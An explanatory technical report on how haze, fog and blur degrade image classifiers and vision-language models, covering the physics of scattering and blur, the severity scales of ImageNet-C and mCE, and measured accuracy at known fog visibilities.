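# Recognising objects in haze, fog and blur when training data contain few such images

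## What do haze, fog and blur do to a picture?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "lorry" or "teapot". Engineers gather a training set, a large collection of pictures each labelled with the right class, and a training procedure adjusts the millions of numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. For more than a decade the program has usually been a neural network. The method works very well on clear photographs, but less well on kinds of picture that are rare in the training set. Common examples are photographs taken in haze or fog, or with a moving or badly focused camera.

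In *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018) used Caltech-256, a collection of 30,607 photographs in 257 classes. They used 60 photographs from each class for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy is R/N, where R is the number of test pictures the network names correctly and N is the total number of test pictures. The training and test pictures must be kept separate because a network can do well on pictures it was trained on by nearly memorising them.

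One of their networks, VGGNet-16, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 257 scores, one per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores s into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier answers with the first class, and its confidence is 0.84, the largest probability. Vision-language models (VLMs) take a picture and a question and answer in text. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measure a VLM's confidence in the same way, as the highest probability among the answer options.

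The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The formula doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training set, and even a plain grey rectangle gets 257 probabilities that add up to one. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these" or "too foggy to tell" unless someone builds one in.

Test pictures unlike the training pictures, usually called out-of-distribution, are a problem because training lowers the average error over the training pictures. If one in a thousand of those shows fog, getting every foggy one wrong barely raises that average. A good score on clear test pictures is evidence only of how well the model recognises objects in clear pictures.

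### Haze and fog

Droplets and dust in the air do two things at once. They scatter part of the object's light away from the camera, and they scatter light from the sun and sky into the camera's line of sight. Meteorologists call the second part airlight; in a photograph it is the pale veil. One equation covers both:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·z)

I is the brightness that the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would have recorded in clean air. A is the brightness of the veil at its thickest, which in practice is the brightness of the foggy horizon. z is the distance from the camera to the object in metres, and the attenuation coefficient β, per metre, measures the density of the fog. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, so I is a mixture of t parts J and 1 − t parts A. In a colour picture, the equation applies separately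 to red, green and blue, and in fog β is about the same for all three.

Visibility follows from this in a few lines. Put an object of brightness J in front of the horizon sky, which has brightness A. Its contrast against the sky is the difference divided by the sky's brightness:

(I − A)/A = t·(J − A)/A

So the contrast is whatever it was at close range, times t. This is Koschmieder's law, from 1924, and WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, builds on it. For a black object J = 0 and the contrast has size t. Koschmieder took 2 percent as the faintest contrast an eye can pick out. Set exp(−β·V) = 0.02, take logarithms, and β·V = ln 50 = 3.912, or

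V = 3.912/β

The 2 percent threshold is a disputed convention. WMO lists proposals from 0.77 to 20 percent and uses 5 percent, which gives V ≈ 3/β. Weather stations also use 5 percent; the sensors described in the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* report the distance over which a beam of light drops to 5 percent. Computer vision researchers use both thresholds. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2019) uses 5 percent, which gives a fog with β = 0.02 a visibility of about 150 m. The 2 percent threshold puts the same fog at 196 m. Anyone comparing visibility figures across papers should first check which threshold each uses, since the choice changes the figure by nearly a third.

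In a fog with V = 100 m, the 2 percent rule gives β = 0.039 per metre. The table shows a black object at increasing distances from the camera, with A = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value Fauzan and Surya chose.

| Distance | Contrast left (t) | Recorded brightness of the black object | 8-bit values from black object to horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 0.00 | 0 to 231 |
| 10 m | 68% | 0.26 | 139 to 231 |
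| 50 m | 14% | 0.69 | 216 to 231 |
| 100 m | 2% | 0.78 | 229 to 231 |
| 200 m | 0.04% | 0.80 | 231 only |

The last column depends on how image files store brightness. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness steps per colour (8 bits), spaced along a curve called sRGB that gives more of the steps to dark tones. The haze equation describes physical light, so a careful simulation undoes the curve, applies the equation and encodes the result again, as Fauzan and Surya did. Fog shifts everything towards the bright end, where the steps are coarse. At 100 m, only three values cover the whole range from black to horizon grey.

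The share of contrast an object keeps depends only on z/V, the ratio of its distance to the visibility. An object at half the visibility keeps 14 percent, whether it is near in thick fog or far away in thin fog. Knowing that a photograph was taken in fog is therefore not enough to tell how much contrast its objects have lost. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, and at that limit a person ten metres from the camera loses about 3 percent of their contrast.

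Contrast can be defined in two ways. One is the brightness difference between two neighbouring patches at the same distance, which is multiplied by t. People who build cameras often divide that difference by the sum of the two brightnesses, and the veil raises the sum, so this contrast falls further. *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit Through Atmospheric Scattering Media* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives a value of 1/(2·exp(β·z) − 1) for the second definition, for a black-and-white target whose white is as bright as the horizon. In the example fog, that gives 51 percent at 10 m, 8 percent at 50 m and 1 percent at 100 m. At long range, these values are about half of those in the table.

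The equation is standard, and most synthetic fog in this field comes from it, but it requires A and β to be the same everywhere in the picture. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *AdvHaze* that A varies across the picture when the sun is low, and β varies when the haze is drifting and patchy. The equation also leaves out the slight blur that scattering adds.

The distances are a weaker spot, I·e. the z in the exponent, because ordinary photographs come without them. Fauzan and Surya estimated them with a second neural network and got a median scene depth of 13.8 m, on a scale that nobody has verified for those photographs. If the true distances are twice as long, every visibility they report doubles too. Pei and colleagues used normalised distances with no unit at all, so their β orders the hazy pictures from light to dense but does not convert into metres. (Many benchmarks skip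 physics altogether and rank severity from 1 to 5.)

### Blur

Blur has to do with where the light lands. Light from one point of the scene should reach one pixel, and in a blurred picture it reaches several. If every point spreads in the same way, the blurred picture is a convolution of the clear one, meaning that each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixels around it:

G(x) = Σ H(u)·F(x − u) + N(x), summed over all offsets u

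F is the clear picture, G is the blurred one, N is the camera's noise, and H is the kernel, a small grid of weights. Pei and colleagues use this form for motion blur, with a kernel that has a length and an angle. Because the weights add up to one, blur, unlike haze, does not change the average brightness.

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into the shape of the lens opening, roughly a disc. Movement during the exposure smears the point into a line. A Gaussian, which looks like a soft round blob, approximates the combined effect of many small blurs. Chen and colleagues use one Gaussian for blur from the lens and another for blur from the sensor.

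| Blur | Kernel | Fraction of contrast left at frequency f |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus, radius r | 1/(πr²) inside a disc of radius r, 0 outside | 2·J₁(2πrf)/(2πrf), where J₁ is a Bessel function |
| Motion, length l, angle a | 1/l along a line of l pixels at angle a, 0 elsewhere | sin(πlf)/(l·sin(πf)), for stripes at right angles to the movement |
| Gaussian, width σ | exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))/(2πσ²) | exp(−2π²σ²f²) |

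The frequency f measures how fine a pattern is. Light and dark stripes with a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel repeat every ten pixels, so each stripe is five pixels wide. The highest possible frequency is 0.5, where light and dark pixels alternate. Any picture is a sum of such stripe patterns at different spacings and angles. These kernels change the contrast of each pattern but not its spacing, so the last column fully describes what the blur does.

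After a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels, stripes 25 pixels wide (f = 0.02 cycles per pixel) keep 97 percent of their contrast. Stripes five pixels wide (f = 0.1) keep exp(−0.79), or about 45 percent, and stripes two pixels wide (f = 0.25) keep 0.7 percent. The blur therefore removes fine detail such as fur, lettering and the spokes of a wheel, but barely changes the outline of a bicycle.

Motion blur and defocus can remove all contrast at some frequencies and reverse it at others. If a camera moves by ten pixels during the exposure, stripes across the direction of movement keep 64 percent of their contrast at f = 0.05 and none at f = 0.1, where each blurred pixel averages one whole light-and-dark cycle. At f = 0.15 they keep 22 percent, but light stripes come out dark and dark ones light. Stripes parallel to the movement lose no contrast. A defocus disc with a radius of four pixels affects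 stripes in every direction, first removing all contrast near f = 0.15 and then reversing it beyond that.

The effect of blur depends on its width in pixels in the picture that reaches the network. If a photograph 2,240 pixels wide has two pixels of blur, scaling it down to 224 pixels wide reduces the blur to a fifth of a pixel, which hardly matters. Scaling a photograph down does not reduce the effect of fog in this way.

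At 50 m in the example fog, coarse and fine stripes both keep 14 percent of their contrast, whereas the σ = 2 blur preserves nearly all of the coarse pattern and almost none of the fine one. Which loss harms a classifier more depends on the frequencies its network relies on. Fog also affects distant objects more, so it can leave a dog at five metres quite clear and completely hide the lorry behind it. Camera shake smears both by about the same amount, and defocus depends on how far each one is from the plane in focus. Distant objects also cover fewer pixels, so in fog the faintest objects tend to be the smallest.

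### Reversible and permanent loss

Some of this damage alters the picture but leaves the information in the file, so a network could in principle learn to work with it, or software could undo it first. Other damage removes information that neither more training nor better software can recover, so they can only guess at it from context.

With a perfect camera, haze would belong entirely to the first kind. Anyone who knew A and t could solve the haze equation for the clear picture:

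J = (I − A·(1 − t))/t

Treibitz and Schechner, in *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation*, show that noise limits how much detail can be recovered from a hazy picture. Their synthetic scene extends from 1 to 30 km through haze with β = 0.2 per kilometre, and its far end looks blank. Stretching the contrast region by region makes every object visible again, even where t is only 0.25%. When they add a little noise to the same picture before stretching it, the small distant details do not return.

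Dividing by t multiplies the noise along with the signal, by 7 at 50 m in the example fog and by 50 at 100 m. The veil also adds noise of its own, because light arrives as separate photons whose number varies at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average will be off by about 100 from one shot to the next. On a clear day, the difference between black and white is 10,000 photons, against a fluctuation of 100. At t = 0.02 the difference is only 200, but the fluctuation is still about 100, because light from the veil replaces the photons lost from the object. Software can subtract the veil's average brightness, but not its random variation. A better camera design can't remove this noise either, though collecting more light reduces its relative size.

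Treibitz and Schechner model the variance of the noise as a constant plus a part that grows with the recorded brightness. The constant includes readout noise and the rounding of brightness to whole steps. They find that, for a pattern of frequency f, averaging neighbouring pixels over the best window improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1/sin(πf), which is 16 at f = 0.02, about 3 at f = 0.1 and no improvement at 0.5. Noise therefore hides small details before large shapes. The model includes no blur, so in a real camera the noise alone is enough for dense haze to remove fine detail.

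Their formula gives a rough estimate for the example fog, using the values they measured for a Nikon D100, an object that differs from its background by a quarter of the brightness range, and a required signal-to-noise ratio of 2. The finest details begin to drop out at about 55 m at the low-noise setting (ISO 200), and at 26 m at ISO 800, where the camera amplifies a weaker signal. At 100 m, a feature must be about 9 pixels wide to be recoverable at ISO 200, and about 31 pixels wide at ISO 800.

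Treibitz and Schechner also tested their formula outdoors. They photographed a village 18 km away through haze with t of about 0.05, first with a 300 mm lens setting and just afterwards with 90 mm. After contrast stretching, houses about 10 m across were clear in the first picture and invisible in the second. Neither pixel size nor blur from the air explains the difference, because the pixels at 90 mm could have resolved 1.6 m and both pictures were taken through the same air. The formula had put the smallest recoverable object at 3 to 8 m for the 300 mm setting and 16 to 39 m for the 90 mm setting, depending on the colour channel. The pictures match these predictions well, but they come from one scene and one camera. The bound covers only simple linear averaging. Treibitz and Schechner suspect that more sophisticated filters would have a similar limit, but say that this still needs checking.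 The bound also does not apply directly to classification, because a network may be able to recognise a house from its outline alone.

Rounding is the other way a picture permanently loses information. In the table above, the black object and the horizon both round to 231 at 200 m, so no formula can separate them again. At 100 m three values remain, and stretching them over the whole brightness range gives a picture with only three tones.

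Whether noise or rounding limits detection first depends on the camera. Chen and colleagues tested this in a fog chamber in Shanghai, with a printed test chart 16 m from two cameras. In their model, a pattern is detectable if its contrast exceeds both three times the noise and the smallest step the sensor can record. The step size was the main limit for the 8-bit camera, and noise was the main limit for the 16-bit camera. The cameras also had different lenses and recorded different wavelengths, so bit depth may not explain the whole difference. Contrast-enhancing software let the 8-bit camera work through about 12 percent more fog, measured as β·z, with less gain for small objects. In the open air, with the chart 5 km away, averaging 200 frames extended the 16-bit camera's range by a factor of 1.2. Most of the improvement came within the first 100 frames, after which the remaining noise was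 of a kind that averaging does not remove. A classifier that gets one 8-bit photograph has neither of these aids.

Software can undo blur in the same way, dividing each frequency by the fraction of its contrast that survived. For Gaussian blur that fraction never reaches zero, so with perfect data the whole picture could be recovered. In practice, for σ = 2, the division multiplies noise by about 140 at f = 0.25 and by several hundred million at 0.5. Treibitz and Schechner (2012) describe the classical view that high frequencies are lost because blur pushes them below the noise. Rounding also limits recovery. Stripes that span the full 8-bit range, 127 steps either side of mid-grey, shrink to less than one step either side at f = 0.25 and to a tenth of a step at 0.3, too little for the file to record reliably. Motion and defocus blur also reduce contrast to exactly zero at some frequencies,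 and division could not recover those even with a perfect camera.

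## How is severity measured, and how much accuracy is lost at each level?

Most published accuracy figures for degraded pictures come with a severity rank from 1 to 5, and few come with a visibility in metres or a blur width in pixels. The ranks go back to ImageNet-C, a set of test pictures made by damaging ordinary photographs and introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018). A rank only orders the levels of one type of degradation, so the accuracy lost at "severity 4" depends heavily on how the makers of the test set chose their levels.

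### How ImageNet-C was built

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs that networks do not train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote 15 programs that each imitate one kind of damage, which they call a corruption, and ran each program on the validation photographs at five strengths. This produced 75 damaged versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million pictures in total according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression, and they include fog, defocus blur and motion blur.

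The benchmark's one rule is that networks may train on any images except those with these 75 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well they handle corruptions they have not seen before. The final version of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) keeps the rule, though it is doubtful whether a model trained on billions of web images can satisfy it.

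Hendrycks and Dietterich generated their fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method, rather than the haze equation. The algorithm starts with random brightnesses at the corners of a square and sets the midpoint to their average plus a random amount. It then repeats this on smaller and smaller squares, reducing the random amount each time. This produces a patchy, cloud-like texture that differs from one photograph to the next. The fog program adds this texture to the picture and rescales the result to the normal brightness range.

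This procedure does not depend on distance, so a dog five metres away and a lorry fifty metres away lose the same share of their contrast. In real fog with a visibility of 100 m, the dog would keep 82 percent of its contrast and the lorry 14 percent.

The defocus blur is closer to real optics. The program spreads each point over a disc with a radius of 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels for severities 1 to 5. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) lists these settings and a slight smoothing of the disc. The lowest frequency at which a disc of radius r removes all contrast is about 0.61/r cycles per pixel, so stripes about two and a half pixels wide disappear at severity 1 and stripes about eight pixels wide disappear at severity 5. In a picture 224 pixels across, a dog's muzzle can be just eight pixels wide.

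*Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) notes that ImageNet-C simplifies motion blur by always making it follow a straight line. A hand-held camera usually wobbles, so its blur is less regular.

### Mean corruption error

To compare networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the five severities into one number. Let E_s be a network's error rate at severity s, meaning the share of pictures it gets wrong. The corruption error for fog is then

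CE_fog = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

A model's error on each corruption is divided by the error of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, on the same corruption. Without this division, the hard corruptions would dominate the result, because fog, for example, hides an object's class more often than a change of brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 resulting corruption errors. Researchers usually multiply it by 100, which gives AlexNet a score of 100. Lower scores are better.

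| Network | Error on clear pictures | Fog | Defocus blur | Motion blur | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 84 | 92 | 93 | 93.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 75 | 89 | 90 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 78 | 84 | 87 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 66 | 75 | 78 | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 makes 55 percent as many mistakes as AlexNet on clear pictures, 66 percent as many in fog, 75 percent in defocus blur and 78 percent in motion blur. The improvement on clear pictures therefore carried over only partly to degraded ones, and less to blur than to fog.

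Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clear pictures before dividing:

Relative CE = Σ(E_s − E_clear) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

This measures how much accuracy a network loses, whatever accuracy it starts from. By this measure, the newer networks were slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that nearly all the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy.

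ResNet-50's score of 66 in fog means its error is 66 percent of AlexNet's, so working out how often it fails requires AlexNet's error rate in the same fog. If AlexNet does at least as badly in fog as on clear pictures, its error rate in fog is between 43.5 and 100 percent, which puts ResNet-50's average error rate between 29 and 66 percent.

### What blur does to ordinary classifiers

Two years before ImageNet-C, Dodge and Karam (2016) measured blur in pixels rather than ranks in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. They applied Gaussian blur with σ from 1 to 9 pixels to 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures, ten from each class, and tested four networks trained on ImageNet: a version of AlexNet, VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

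All four models lost a lot of accuracy at moderate blur. In one example, a Persian cat that had been recognised correctly was labelled a "toy poodle" after a blur of σ = 2, which removes the fur's texture but preserves the outline.

Dodge and Karam also reduced contrast by blending each picture with plain grey, in steps of a tenth. This is mathematically the haze equation with a grey veil and the same t at every pixel. The networks performed much better on these pictures than on blurred ones, and VGG-16 performed best. This early result suggests that a uniform veil harms classification less than the loss of fine detail does. We can infer little from it about dense fog, where visibility depends on distance.

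More recent networks show a similar gap. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) covers CLIP, which learned to match web pictures to captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. People use both of these large networks as a base for many tasks. The CLIP classifier started at 92.0 percent accuracy and lost 3.7 percentage points in fog and 10.3 in defocus blur. The DINOv2 classifier started at 94.1 percent and lost 3.2 points in fog and 7.1 in defocus blur. These figures are averages over the strengths of each degradation, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost at each strength.

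Scores for single severities are harder to find for recent classifiers, partly because the standard metric adds the scores for all severities together. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) reports some for blur, comparing eight methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to tiny images in ten classes. The table omits one method that did far worse than the other seven.

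| Network | Blur | Accuracy at severity 2 | Accuracy at severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small version) | Motion | 64–74% | 59–65% |
| DINOv3 (small version) | Defocus | 72–81% | 67–74% |
| CLIP | Motion | 79–81% | 65–74% |

When motion blur increases by one severity level, DINOv3, a network from 2025, loses 5 to 8 points of accuracy and CLIP loses 7 to 15, depending on the method. These results may not apply to ordinary photographs because they come from CIFAR pictures, which are 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption tests on pictures of that size do not predict robustness on larger ones.

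### Accuracy at a known visibility

Fauzan and Surya measured severity in metres instead of ranks. They used small vision-language models rather than ordinary classifiers, but the main task is still classification, in which the model has to pick one of four names for an object.

They started with the validation photographs of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. To keep fog plausible, they accepted only photographs with a vehicle or another outdoor object. The object to name had to fill between 3 and 50 percent of the picture and measure at least 48 pixels on its shorter side. They drew 1,000 of the 1,146 photographs that qualified and chose one target object in each, favouring rare categories so that people would not make up most of the targets.

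Fauzan and Surya then used the haze equation to add fog to each photograph at eight visibilities, starting at 250 m and halving each time down to 1.95 m. Afterwards, they drew a red box around the target to show the model where to look. They asked, "What is the object inside the red box?" and offered the correct category and three categories absent from the picture as possible answers. Random guessing would give 25 percent accuracy.

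The table gives the results, with clear pictures in the top row. The second column was calculated for this report, using the haze equation for a surface 13.8 m away (the median scene depth in the paper's photographs), and does not come from the paper's tables.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 13.8 m | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-2B | Gemma-4-E2B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
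| Clear | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| 250 m | 81% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 88% |
| 125 m | 65% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 88% |
| 62.5 m | 42% | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| 31.3 m | 18% | 92% | 93% | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 15.6 m | 3% | 74% | 74% | 67% | 68% | 54% |
| 7.8 m | 0.1% | 38% | 41% | 31% | 36% | 28% |
| 3.9 m | 0.0001% | 25% | 31% | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| 1.95 m | ≈ 0 | 25% | 31% | 24% | 29% | 25% |

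Down to 62.5 m the fog costs almost nothing. Qwen3-VL-2B loses two points between a clear picture and a visibility of 62.5 m, then 59 points between there and 7.8 m, and at 3.9 m it is guessing. The other models follow nearly the same curve. Fauzan and Surya summarise each curve by its half-way visibility, the point at which accuracy has fallen half of the way from its clear value to chance. For the five models this lies between 12.1 and 15.9 m. (Most of them remain confident well beyond that point.)

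The shape of the curve follows from the haze equation. Since t = exp(−3.912·z/V), halving the visibility doubles the exponent, which squares t. An object that keeps 42 percent of its contrast at one level keeps 18 percent at the next, then 3 percent, then a tenth of a percent. The early steps leave enough contrast for the models to classify the object, and then two steps remove nearly all of it. Accuracy should therefore fall sharply for any classifier that needs some minimum contrast.

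Accuracy is still 54 to 74 percent at a visibility of 15.6 m, which is a little surprising because a surface at the median depth keeps only 3 percent of its contrast, or a few brightness steps in an 8-bit file. One likely reason is that the targets are nearer than the median. An object that fills much of the frame tends to be close to the camera, and at 5 m it would keep 29 percent of its contrast.

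Two checks suggest that the models have no useful information left in the most degraded images. On a plain grey picture with a red box, they scored between 24 and 30 percent, about the same as in the thickest fog. When Fauzan and Surya asked about one photograph but showed another, the models scored 25 to 29 percent. So the models can't work out the answer from the position of the box or the list of options. The options did influence the answers in an earlier trial with 200 photographs, where scores on a blank picture fell to between 11 and 16 percent, below chance, because the wrong options were too tempting. Fauzan and Surya rebalanced them before the main study.

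Accuracy also depends on the type of question. In a second task, the models answered yes or no to questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a bus?" Accuracy began to fall at slightly better visibilities than in the first task, with half-way points between 15.6 and 21.0 m, and ended at 50 percent, which is chance for two answers. In the thickest fog, the models for which Fauzan and Surya give a breakdown were answering "no" to practically everything rather than guessing at random, so they were right almost only when the correct answer was "no". In such fog, an application that asks "is there a person on the road?" would almost always get "no", even when someone was there.

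### ImageNet-C fog in metres

Fauzan and Surya also applied ImageNet-C's fog to the same 1,000 photographs to find what visibility each rank corresponds to. For each photograph and rank, they measured what share of the clear picture's brightness differences remained in the foggy one, then looked for the visibility at which physical fog leaves the same share.

| ImageNet-C fog severity | Contrast left in the file | Matching visibility (median) | Middle half of the photographs | Accuracy, worst to best model |
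|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 110 m | 70–174 m | 89–98% |
| 2 | 33% | 82 m | 51–132 m | 89–99% |
| 3 | 28% | 67 m | 40–112 m | 89–98% |
| 4 | 28% | 65 m | 40–112 m | 87–98% |
| 5 | 24% | 55 m | 33–96 m | 85–97% |

All five ImageNet-C severity levels lie on the flat part of the curve. The models lose between one and four points of accuracy from severity 1 to severity 5. Testing with ImageNet-C alone would therefore miss the problem these models have in fog of 10 m, though it would correctly show that they cope with fog of 55 m.

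The contrast in the table is lower than the listed visibilities imply. At a visibility of 110 m, a surface 13.8 m away should keep 61 percent of its contrast, not 40 percent. The difference probably comes from the sRGB curve, which makes contrast in the file shrink faster than contrast in the light itself as fog brightens the picture.

The visibility that matches a given severity also varies by a factor of 6 to 8 between photographs, because a veil that ignores distance resembles thick fog in a close-up and thin fog in a landscape. Severities 3 and 4 use equally strong clouds and differ only in the roughness of their texture. The matching visibility falls at every step from 1 to 5 in only 52 percent of the photographs.

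Fauzan and Surya had planned to use a different measure, the ratio of overall brightness variation before and after the fog. It gave 128, 114, 123, 141 and 152 m, which would mean that the fog thins out towards severity 5. This happened because the cloud adds its own light and dark patches, which register as contrast. They report that they switched to the present measure after seeing this result. The replacement makes better physical sense, but it deserves some caution because they chose it after seeing the data.

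The unverified scale of the estimated distances matters less for this comparison. If the true distances are twice as long, the models fail at 24 to 32 m instead of 12 to 16 m, but ImageNet-C's severity 5 also corresponds to 110 m instead of 55 m. The ratio stays at about 3.5 to 4.5, so the finding that ImageNet-C's severity levels end before the point where the models fail would still hold. However, monocular depth estimates also contain many errors that differ from object to object, for example on reflective surfaces, and these could change the ratio.

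The fog is also synthetic, with all the simplifications of the haze equation. The models have between 2 and 5 billion parameters, which is small for vision-language models in 2026, and larger ones may stay accurate in thicker fog. Gemma-4-E2B was run on only the first 600 photographs and Qwen3-VL-4B on only the first 400. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows at what visibility a person would start to fail the same test. The study has not been peer reviewed.

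The result also does not show that ImageNet-C fog is harmless in general, because the severity at which a model starts to fail depends partly on which classes it has to tell apart. ResNet-50 had to choose among 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog, and its advantage over AlexNet shrank noticeably in the same fog. A model that only has to tell a bus from a bench, a boat and a bird needs much less detail from the picture. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of CLIP and similar networks, leaves out severity 5 of every corruption on the grounds that it often hides the object. That is hard to reconcile with scores of 85 to 97 percent at fog severity 5, unless the reason was meant for other corruptions or the harder labels explain the difference.

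### Equal ranks, unequal difficulty

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose ImageNet-C's severity settings separately for each corruption, and no common unit exists for comparing them, so severity 3 fog need not be as severe as severity 3 blur. From severity 1 to 5, the contrast remaining under fog falls from 40 to 24 percent, while the radius of the defocus disc more than triples.

Dividing a network's errors by AlexNet's makes fog and defocus equally hard for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50 scores 66 on fog and 75 on defocus, so the division does not give a measure of severity that holds across networks. A network that relies on outlines would presumably do well on different corruptions from one that relies on texture.

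Severity can also be checked by measuring the damage in the picture itself. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) did this for detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures. A detector draws boxes around objects instead of giving the whole picture one label, and its usual score is recall, the share of people it finds. *AegisBench* has three levels for each of nine degradations. For eight of the nine, a measured property of the picture had to change steadily from level to level. This property was overall contrast for haze and the sharpness of edges for motion blur.

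This makes the levels of one degradation trustworthy, but it does not make different degradations comparable. At level 3, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489 on their scale), and both let through about a quarter of the light. In SARD, one of their two collections, the detector YOLOv11 finds 89 percent of the people in clear pictures, 39 percent in the smoke and 6 percent in the dust. Detection was worse in dust than in smoke in all 18 comparisons of detector, collection and level. The dust has a brown veil, a different pattern of thick and thin patches, and coarse grain near the lens, and they have not yet tested which of these lowers detection. If two hazes of nearly equal contrast can affect detection this differently, a single contrast figure can't put fog and blur on one scale.

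The accuracy lost at a given level of blur also depends on the size of the object. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their motion blur to the width of the picture, so level 3 gives a smear of 16 pixels in the SARD pictures, which are 640 pixels wide, and 100 pixels in the HERIDAL pictures, which are 4,000 pixels wide. Most people in both collections are between 32 and 96 pixels in size. In SARD the smear is shorter than most people, and the three detectors still find 33 to 48 percent of the people. In HERIDAL it is longer than most people, and the detectors find almost nobody (0 to 0.3 percent).

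Hasan and Peng (2026) avoid this problem in *CrowdCC*, which tests programs that count people in crowds. They set the length of the motion blur by the typical distance between neighbouring heads, so the blur scales with the size of the people in the image. They also warn that their three levels are in order of severity within each type of degradation, but that the same level is not necessarily equally difficult across types. On average over 26 counting programs, out-of-focus blur on distant people raised the counting error by 99 percent, and haze that thickens with distance raised it by 84 percent. With other settings, the haze could easily have raised the error more than the blur. For an image classifier, the natural equivalent would be to measure blur as a fraction of the object's width, and fog as the fraction of the object's contrast that remains.

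### What an average hides

Suppose that two classifiers have the following error rates at severities 1 to 5.

| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 95% | 175 |
| B | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 175 |

Corruption error depends only on the sum of the errors across severity levels, so A and B get the same score even though A stops working altogether in thick fog. A is the better choice for someone who can switch the system off in those conditions, and B for someone who can't.

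The average also depends on where the scale ends. Qwen3-VL-2B averages 68 percent accuracy over Fauzan and Surya's eight visibilities, although its accuracy is close to that only at 15.6 m. Without the two thickest fogs, the average would be 83 percent. On the same type of question, it averages 98 percent over the five ImageNet-C severities.

Averaging over different degradations is worse still. At level 3 on SARD, YOLOv11 finds 86 percent of the people in rain and none in low light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a single robustness score, the figure a vendor is most likely to quote, would reduce this range to one number. They recommend reporting a separate figure for each condition and, for blur, the sizes of the image and the object as well. For fog, the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance would be more useful to an engineer than an mCE, as long as the distances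 it is based on are right.

### Real blur and real fog

These results would matter less if synthetic degradations were a poor guide to real ones, as some researchers had suggested about ImageNet-C. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports a direct test for blur using Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 Flickr photographs found by searching for the name of an ImageNet class together with the word "blurry". Basart's *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) also describes the set.

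The test compares four ways of making a classifier more robust: a larger network, self-attention (which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other), training on more pictures beforehand, and more varied artificial changes to the training pictures (augmentation). All four reduced errors on both ImageNet-C and the real blurry photographs. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment, two augmentation methods that don't use ImageNet-C's own corruptions, gave the lowest error on the real photographs and had also set a record on ImageNet-C.

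This is good evidence that synthetic blur is a reliable way to choose between training methods. The tests weren't simply easy, since some of the same methods hardly helped with other changes in the pictures, such as shopfronts photographed in another country. But the evidence shows only the direction of the effect. It doesn't show that a classifier with 60 percent accuracy at severity 3 will have 60 percent on photographs that people call blurry, or which severity such photographs resemble. The search word also covers anything from slightly missed focus to deliberately smeared lights at night.

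The benefit of larger networks may also have a limit. In *Larger is not Better*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested many networks on ImageNet-C and related sets and found that those with more than 100 million parameters gained very little further robustness. Both results can be right, since the large ResNets in the earlier comparison were below that size.

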